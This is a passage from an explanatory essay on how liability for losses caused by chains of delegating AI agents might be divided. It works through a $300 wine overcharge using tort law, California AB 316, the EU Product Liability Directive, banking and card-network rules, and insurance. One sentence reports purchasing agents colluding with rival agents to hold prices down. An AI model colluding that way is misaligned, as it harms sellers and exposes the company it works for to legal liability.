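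An employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Gabison and Xian explain that this *vicarious liability* doesn't extend to independent contractors, and that courts distinguish employees from contractors by looking at the contract and the degree of control. B told C what to buy and how much to spend, but B's operator couldn't rewrite C's software or stop it from serving other customers, so C's operator looks much more like a contractor. Srinivasan's objection that nobody authorized C's specific actions is less convincing, because employers are liable for many employee actions they never authorized.

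B's operator could still be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian write that a person who picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection, but that negligent supervision is the better theory when an AI agent picks further agents. A's operator would then argue that B's operator should have monitored which agents B hired and whether they kept to their limits. If the court allowed a claim for purely financial loss, a company that never compared charges with limits would have a weak defense, because doing so takes little effort.

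Companies whose careless acts combine to cause one loss can be liable together as joint wrongdoers. The claimant has to show what each company contributed, which requires records of the agents' messages. The overcharge is fairly easy to prove, because C's limit and its order are in writing. The mistake about which Saturday was meant would be much harder to prove, because B's message was ambiguous and C's reading of it was reasonable.

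*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that tracing an outcome to the decisions behind it is difficult even within a single agent. It suggests borrowing from corporate law, which holds a firm liable as one entity instead of dividing the blame among its employees. But a firm has its own assets and usually lasts for years, whereas the chain A, B and C formed for one dinner owns nothing, so somebody would have to put up money for it before anyone could usefully sue it.

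### What California's AB 316 changes

California Civil Code section 1714.46 (AB 316) took effect on January 1, 2026. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself against a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which such a defense had succeeded, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. The committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read an early version of the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly permits evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

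C's operator therefore can't avoid paying the $300 by arguing that C decided on its own to buy thirty bottles. It can still argue that B's message was misleading, or that A's operator should never have released an unrestricted card number. The other two operators can likewise blame C's operator. AB 316 prevents all three from blaming the software, but it doesn't specify how a court should divide the $300 among them.

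The scope of the word "used" is also unclear. B hired C, so B's operator probably used C. A's operator could argue that it neither developed nor used C and may therefore blame C's autonomy. Srinivasan notes that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defense when several companies' agents interact, and asks legislators to clarify how the companies should share liability.

### The EU's new product rules

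The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if another company built it.

The directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026, and member states have to put it into national law by December 9. Many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

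The new rules won't cover the $300, even where they are in force. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. It also leaves pure economic loss to other areas of law, so it covers neither an overcharge nor a useless collection slot. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money that customers lose through an agent.

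The result would be different if the dinner made someone ill. Suppose Dana tells A that one guest has a nut allergy and A passes this on, but D, the food agent, ignores it and orders a peanut curry, which puts the guest in the hospital. That is a personal injury, and D's manufacturer is liable if the failure makes D a defective product.

Whether A's manufacturer is also liable depends on whether D was a component within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls another company's component if it authorizes or consents to it. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't by itself count as consent. An assistant advertised with a built-in catering service would probably meet the test, while one that can call any agent in a public directory might not. The distinction works for televisions and video apps, but with agents, a company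 could avoid liability by paying less attention to which ones its product hires.

If both manufacturers are liable, the guest can claim the full amount from either, and neither can exclude its liability through its terms of service. The one that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law, unless it has waived that right by contract, as it may have done if the other is a small software company. A court must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. So a guest in the hospital would be much more likely to be compensated than Dana is to recover the price of the wine.

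The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

### How other chains divide losses

Banks faced a similar problem long before computers. A customer deposited a cheque drawn on a distant bank, and the local bank sent it through one or more other banks to collect the money. Courts disagreed about who should bear the loss if one of these other banks lost the cheque or failed before passing the money on.

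Under the *New York rule*, the customer's bank was liable for every bank it used. The bank only had to choose the next bank carefully and instruct it properly under the *Massachusetts rule*, on the reasoning that the customer had consented to the use of other banks, which became her legal agents. Section 4-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code adopted the Massachusetts rule.

The New York rule would make A's operator liable to Dana for the $300 even if it had chosen B carefully. In that case, the Massachusetts rule would let it refuse the refund and leave her to pursue C's operator. The Massachusetts rule was tolerable for cheques because regulators supervise banks and each bank stamps the cheques it handles, but Dana might have to sue a two-person company she has never heard of.

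Wire transfers work differently. Under section 4A-402 of the Code, each bank in the chain must refund the sender that paid it, with interest, if the transfer never reaches the recipient's bank. If an intermediary has failed and can't refund, the loss falls on whoever first required its use. That is the customer if the customer insisted on the intermediary, or the customer's bank if the bank chose it. Nobody has to prove that the choice was careless. By analogy, B's operator would bear the $300 loss if C's operator went bankrupt, because B chose C.

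The overcharge resembles a mistake that section 4A-303 covers. A bank that receives an order to send $150 and sends $450 can collect only $150 from its customer, and has to try to recover the other $300 from the recipient. If the same rule applied to agents, the operators of B and C could each pass on only $150 of the charge. The company whose agent exceeded its instructions would bear the other $300, and a court would need only the amount ordered and the amount charged to decide the case.

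Card networks put more responsibility on the company at the top. A *payment facilitator*, such as Square, lets small shops accept cards without their own agreement with a bank. The networks hold the facilitator responsible for disputes involving those shops, and hold its bank responsible for the facilitator. If a florist closes without refunding its customers, the facilitator has to pay. It therefore screens shops and may hold back part of their takings as a reserve. Network rules also prevent one facilitator from operating under another, which keeps the chain of companies short.

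A's operator could play the same role for B and C, holding a reserve from each to cover mistakes. The operators of small agents would probably dislike this, since they would have to wait for some of their money. A network can enforce such a rule only against companies that have agreed to it, and nothing now requires C's operator to join a network.

The EMV liability shift, which reached American shops in October 2015, made responsibility for counterfeit card losses depend on the technology used. Card issuers had usually borne these losses. After the change, if a thief copied a chip card's magnetic stripe and used the copy at a terminal that couldn't read chips, the loss generally moved to the shop's bank, which could pass it on to the shop. The networks didn't have to prove that the shop was careless. Wagman says the shift created a powerful incentive to upgrade.

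A similar rule for agents could put the loss on the first company that passes on an unrestricted card number when a capped payment token is available. Here that is A's operator, which would bear the whole $300 even though C placed the bad order. This seems harsh for one dinner, but the rule would soon lead operators to stop handing out card numbers. It would not prevent mistakes like the wrong Saturday, just as chips did not stop thieves from using stolen card numbers online.

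### The proposals applied to $300

Suppose a court would assign 60% of the fault to C's operator for the order and 20% each to the operators of A and B for passing on the card number. A's operator also developed A, and it has already refunded Dana. In the table, each letter stands for that agent's operator.

| Rule | Loss if all can pay | Loss if C's operator can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Firebreak at A, with no claim against B | A, $300 | A, $300 |
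| Firebreak at B | B, $300 | B, $300 |
| Presumption against A's developer, if nobody rebuts it | A, $300 | A, $300 |
| Joint and several liability | A, $60; B, $60; C, $180 | A, $150; B, $150 |
| Shares by fault | A, $60; B, $60; C, $180 | A, $240; B, $60 |
| Cheapest preventer, if that is C's operator | C, $300 | A, $300 |

**Firebreaks.** Tomašev and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a user to vet an agent several links away. Their *liability firebreak* is a point in the chain, fixed by contract, where an agent must either accept "full, non-transitive liability" for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human for new authority. Since an agent has no money, its operator would have to accept the liability. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, which would include a nonrefundable wine order.

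The first option requires little proof. If the firebreak is at B, A's operator only has to show that the overcharge came from below B. B's operator can also prevent many losses, because B chooses the sub-agents and can cap what they spend. The term "non-transitive" suggests the liability stays with B's operator, although the framework elsewhere lets each company claim from the next under its contract. Allowing that claim seems sensible, because C's operator would otherwise have less reason to fix its software.

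But an operator could put the firebreak in a subsidiary with $100 in the bank, which would be unable to pay for all the losses it promised to cover. Firebreaks therefore need a minimum level of assets or insurance.

The second option could shift the risk back to the user. If B asks Dana to approve C and she taps "yes", C's operator may later argue that she accepted C's mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability. Dana's approval should therefore cover only what her screen shows, such as ten bottles for at most $150.

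Srinivasan suggests that legislators could create a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent, the agent that delegates the work, bears primary responsibility. In Dana's chain the orchestrator is most naturally A, although B also orchestrates C, D and E. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence that another company caused the loss.

A's developer could probably do this for the overcharge by pointing to C's permission for $150 and its order for $450. The evidence about the wrong Saturday might remain unclear, and the developer would then have to pay. That risk gives the developer a strong reason to hire only agents that keep good records. The rule also spares the claimant from investigating companies several links away.

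The presumption works less well when the developer and the operator are different companies. A developer that licenses its software to hundreds of operators may not know which caterers they use, and can't screen them. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a related conflict, in which a company's purchasing agent agrees with rival buyers' agents to hold prices down, and the company and its AI supplier then dispute who should have prevented the agreement. Applying the presumption to the operator that deals with the user would be better. The operator of an obscure assistant could still easily avoid paying by running it through a company with no assets, though this would be hard to do with a well-known assistant.

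Srinivasan also mentions **joint and several liability** as an option. The claimant can collect the full loss from any liable company, and the companies then settle their shares among themselves. Dana would need to prove only that the company she sued was one of those responsible. If C's operator can't pay, courts in some states divide its share among the others, as the table assumes.

This rule protects against companies with no assets because the solvent ones have to cover their shares. A's operator would want to know whether the operators of B and C could pay before letting those agents use Dana's card. But a large operator with a small share of the blame may end up paying for nearly the whole loss. It might respond by hiring only other large companies, and a good independent wine agent would lose business.

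California voters adopted a law to limit this effect. Its stated purpose, in California Civil Code section 1431.1, is to have tort defendants pay in closer proportion to their fault. But the operative section that follows limits each defendant to its own share only for noneconomic harm, such as pain and suffering. Defendants could therefore still be jointly liable for a financial loss like Dana's, if a court allowed the tort claim at all.

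**Shares by fault.** Srinivasan's remaining option is for each company to pay only its own share of the loss, based on its fault. This seems fairest in principle, but someone has to justify the percentages, and even the lawyers' first letters would probably cost more than $300.

It also gives companies the most reason to use shell companies to avoid liability. A group that runs both B and C could put C in a separate company with no assets, and no one could collect C's 60% share. A's operator would then lose $240 because it refunded Dana in full. If it had paid her only its own $60 share, she would have lost $180. So the rule discourages A's operator from giving the quick refund that would help Dana most.

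Wagman wants clear rules before disputes arise and suggests, as one option, making whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost pay for it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar principle and makes an agent's provider primarily responsible when the agent acts outside its permitted scope. Both ideas suggest charging the $300 to C's operator, which knew the limit and could have compared $450 with $150 in one line of code.

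A dishonest operator could leave that line out. A capped payment token protects better against that risk, but only a company further up the chain can arrange one. Which company can prevent the loss at the lowest cost therefore depends on whether C's operator is honest, and a court might need months to find that out. Fixed rules for common mistakes would avoid this inquiry. An operator whose agent exceeds a written limit could bear the excess, as a bank does under section 4A-303, and the company that hired the operator could pay if the operator failed.

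A fixed rule could also cover the wrong Saturday. B's operator would bear the loss if B replaced a clear date with an ambiguous one, and A's operator would bear it if A never obtained the date from Dana. Here A never obtained it, so A's operator would pay. Operators could then put their effort into writing clearer messages instead of excusing mistakes afterward.

Wagman doubts that the industry will adopt such rules on its own because every company writing the standards would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. The EMV shift is a partial counterexample, but the card networks had the power to impose it on shops, and no comparable body controls all the operators in Dana's chain.

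### Insurance and bonds

These rules all depend on someone being able to pay. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before certification. Under a *surety bond*, an outside company pays valid claims if the operator doesn't, then recovers the money from the operator.

Federal law already requires this kind of security from American freight brokers, who arrange for trucking companies to carry other people's goods much as B arranges for C to buy wine. Each broker must hold a $75,000 bond or trust fund, mainly to cover unpaid freight charges. A bond of that size would cover 250 losses of $300. If a faulty update made C overcharge 1,000 customers by $300 each in one night, the bond would pay a quarter of the $300,000 in losses.

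Ordinary business insurance may also help. *Errors and omissions* policies cover financial losses that a company's mistakes cause its customers, which is the kind of loss at issue here. But a policy with a $10,000 deductible pays nothing toward one $300 claim. Many liability policies also exclude obligations that a company accepted by contract and wouldn't otherwise have. Such a policy might not cover an operator's promise under a firebreak, so the operator should ask its insurer before signing.

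Insurers are still working out how to treat AI. In 2025, the startup Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that AI tools cause. It pays out only if the tool performs worse than the insurer expected at the start, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. One order for thirty bottles would probably not qualify, but a sudden run of them might. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

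Insurance works best when losses are independent, as house fires in different cities usually are. Tomašev and colleagues warn that many agents may depend on the same few AI models. If one model update led hundreds of wine agents to misread quantities, the claims would all arrive in the same week. An insurer could limit that risk by requiring capped payment tokens, which would prevent C from spending more than $150 whatever the model did.
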